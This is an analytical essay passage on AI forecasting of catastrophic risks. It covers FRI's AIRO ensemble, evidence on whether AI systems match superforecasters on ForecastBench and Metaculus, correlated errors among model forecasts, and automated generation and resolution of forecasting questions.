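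Some nuclear wars might also belong in the AI category. AIRO counts catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause", but it is unclear whether that would include a war in which an AI warning system falsely reported an attack and a president ordered a launch in response. Some of LEAP's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others considered the older dangers large enough on their own.

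The short-term figures are difficult to reconcile with the longer-term ones. Outside the AI category, AIRO's forecasts imply a risk of about 0.03% for the first 12 months and another 0.6% for the following three years and four months, so the yearly risk would have to rise about sixfold after September 2027. AI could make it easier for people to create a pandemic, which might explain some of the increase, but there is no obvious reason for nuclear war to become so much more likely. A simpler explanation is that the models, like the superforecasters in FRI's surveys, adjust very small probabilities inconsistently when the question changes.

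### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then estimates the risks if the score turns out higher or lower than its median. In September, the combined median for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, a level it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a combined factor of 1.42. Applied to the headline figure, this gives

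0.47% × 1.42 ≈ 0.67%

The increase is only 0.2 percentage points, but six months of slightly faster progress is little new information. If the 75th percentile is typical of the upper half of outcomes, the factor for the lower half must be about 0.58 for the forecasts to be consistent, because the two factors have to average 1. The risk would then be about 2.4 times as high after six months of fast AI progress as after six months of slow progress.

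Based on these numbers and the measure in FRI's conditional trees study, learning which half the index score fell in would be worth about 1.4% of the maximum for a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030. The best question due by 2030 in that study scored 3.55% with superforecasters. The index is less than half as informative by this estimate, but it could still be quite useful because its result will be known in six months.

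The Forecasting Research Institute's white paper for the launch adds forecasts conditional on policy scenarios, which the institute calls preliminary. They show how a model's estimate changes when the prompt assumes a policy. Researchers can change one clause of the policy and ask again, or phrase the same question twenty ways to see if the wording affects the answer. A human panel would not tolerate this much repetition. Researchers can also check whether the forecasts with and without the policy are consistent with the overall forecast.

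However, the forecasts can't show that a policy would work. Like the crux forecasts in the 2024 nuclear survey, they may mix a policy's effects with what its adoption would reveal about the world. A model has also learned from arguments for and against the policy, and may largely reproduce whichever side wrote more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggests asking the AI for the causal effect, since it has no money at stake and no reason to exploit the wording. That seems worth trying, although nobody could grade the answer.

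### How accurate the models are

FRI's case for AIRO depends on evidence that AI models have recently begun to forecast about as well as the best people. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they beat the crowd but were still significantly worse than a group of experts. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead on ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting.

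Some earlier claims of parity rested on backtests, in which models answer questions about events that have already happened. In these tests, a search tool can reveal the answer by finding a page written after the event. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench avoids this problem because nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer. By design, half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as conflict records and share prices. The rest are "market" questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar platforms.

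In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters in an early ranking on dataset questions alone.

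"Indistinguishable" means only that the test did not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common (p = 0.41). The gaps for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind would be less common under the same assumption, with p-values of about 0.15. FRI considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

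The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. FRI last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI answers to later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is good because teamwork and frequent updating had helped superforecasters in the original tournaments. FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

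Dominus (2026), a critic who analysed the leaderboard in August, raised a different problem, which is that forecasters on market questions can see the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Their near-tie therefore shows that both used the market price sensibly, but it is weaker evidence of how well either would forecast questions that have no comparable price, such as whether a tenth of humanity will die.

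Metaculus provides a more direct comparison because its Pro Forecasters answer the same live questions as the AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of leading bots against a team of Pros. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
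| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons. The summer 2026 gap, published on 1 December, is tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the score works like Metaculus' peer score, a gap of 20 points on a yes-or-no question means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A gap of 0.26 points would mean 50.1% instead of 50%.

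Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A bot team's score also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, are similar. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the first two places in the spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer cup on 20 August. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who has since worked with Preseen, wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

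By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. This doesn't quite establish AIRO's accuracy, because the systems FRI named as reaching parity came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, and many of the best bots have specialised software around the underlying model. AIRO instead uses four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with FRI's own research tools.

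### Why short-term skill may not carry over

Forecasting 2050 takes different skills from forecasting next month. Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a long series of past values and estimating how much it usually changes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters thought AI excelled at such questions but struggled with geopolitical judgment, where data are sparse. A model asked about the chance of nuclear war by 2050 has no such series, and the outcome depends partly on governments and technologies that don't yet exist.

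There is also no practical way to test whether the models' 6% or the experts' 2% is the better forecast. By the arithmetic that applied to FRI's 2022 tournament, it would take about 196 independent questions to show that 2% was better, even if 2% was exactly correct. In that tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship with their estimates of long-term risk, so the models' success on ForecastBench gives little reason to prefer their forecast to the experts'.

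Astral Codex Ten illustrates how hard such forecasts are to use. The blogger asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. The blogger still supports the campaign for the treaty, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had been shown to forecast well. This may be correct, but it is also a convenient way to dismiss an unwelcome forecast. Someone who rejects the 1% for this reason should be just as cautious about an AI forecast of catastrophe that they agree with.

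*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the general objection further, arguing that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. Automating the forecasts doesn't answer that objection, though it makes them cheaper and more frequent and makes inconsistencies easier to find, such as AIRO's sudden rise in risk after the first year. AIRO therefore seems more useful for examining how estimates change than for building a policy around the exact figure of 8.5%.

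### Agreement among models

Agreement among models, whether 4 or 200, is not necessarily evidence that their answer is right. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) tested how closely models agree by asking 241 of them, on 6 November 2026, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question came from an earlier survey that 1,321 AI researchers had answered.

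| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Newer models' estimates were even closer together, but no higher. Estimates rose with the model's price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, although it raised the upper end of its range.

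Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgments. The models had no web access, but 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models had probably learned from much of the same text, including published estimates of this risk, and their developers had trained them in similar ways. Their answers may be close to an average of what people have written, and may not show how much those people disagreed.

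Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of averaging. If n forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, relative to that of one forecast, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, averaging four forecasts halves the error and averaging 241 cuts it by 94%. With a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, four forecasts cut the error by only 8% and 241 by 11%, so adding more models would make little difference. AIRO allows one model per family, which should help a little, but two companies made all four models in its first ensemble.

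Web research gives AIRO's models newer information than Kauk's had, but it also lets them find LEAP's results and, in later weeks, could lead them to AIRO's own. If their forecasts move towards those figures, agreement between the human panel and the automated one will be less informative than it looks. FRI could test for this by blocking pages that contain risk estimates and comparing the forecasts with and without the block.

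Human panels have the same weakness, but their members differ in their careers, countries and access to classified information. Participants in the Carnegie workshops disagreed widely, a sign that their forecasts were uncertain. Model forecasts could be just as uncertain but fall within a narrow range, which would hide the uncertainty.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

AI can also help produce forecasting questions, which take people a long time to write carefully. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with AI agents that search the web. Starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, agents proposed 14,073 rough questions, and others added precise resolution criteria. Further agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible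 to resolve automatically. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

The questions covered the last months of 2025, and 168 of them concerned international security and diplomacy. One was whether a NATO member would shoot down a crewed Russian military aircraft in its airspace. Another 61 were about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. In January 2026, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth agent, using a different model, settled disagreements.

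An expert then checked 100 of the answers by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions were too flawed to resolve or lost their data source, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Human forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample of the questions and rejected most of the rest as trivial.

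The researchers also used 500 of the questions to test whether breaking a question into parts improves forecasts. An agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each question. A model researched and forecast these, and the results were added to the material for the main forecast. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data, just short of the usual 95% standard.

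The improvement came entirely from calibration, with the calibration error falling from 0.026 to 0.008. The model became slightly worse at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The sub-questions also brought extra research, most of it done two days later, so the test doesn't show that the decomposition itself caused the improvement. This decomposition differs from the kind used in Samotsvety's London estimate and the Carnegie workshops, because the model could weigh the sub-questions in any way and nobody multiplied their probabilities together.

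Automatically generated questions could test forecasters often on the events that precede a nuclear crisis, such as airspace violations or military alerts. Bosse and colleagues also suggest generating conditional questions about policies. However, an error rate that is tolerable for ordinary questions could ruin a test on rare events. In the hand-checked sample, the system wrongly recorded one event as having happened. If it did so for 1% of the events that don't happen, and the true frequency of the events were also 1%, about half of the recorded events would be false. A forecaster who correctly said 1% would then appear to have given half the right probability.

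The system had the most trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened, because finding no report of it proves little. A web search would certainly turn up a nuclear attack, but it could easily miss a secret change to a command system or an unannounced alert.
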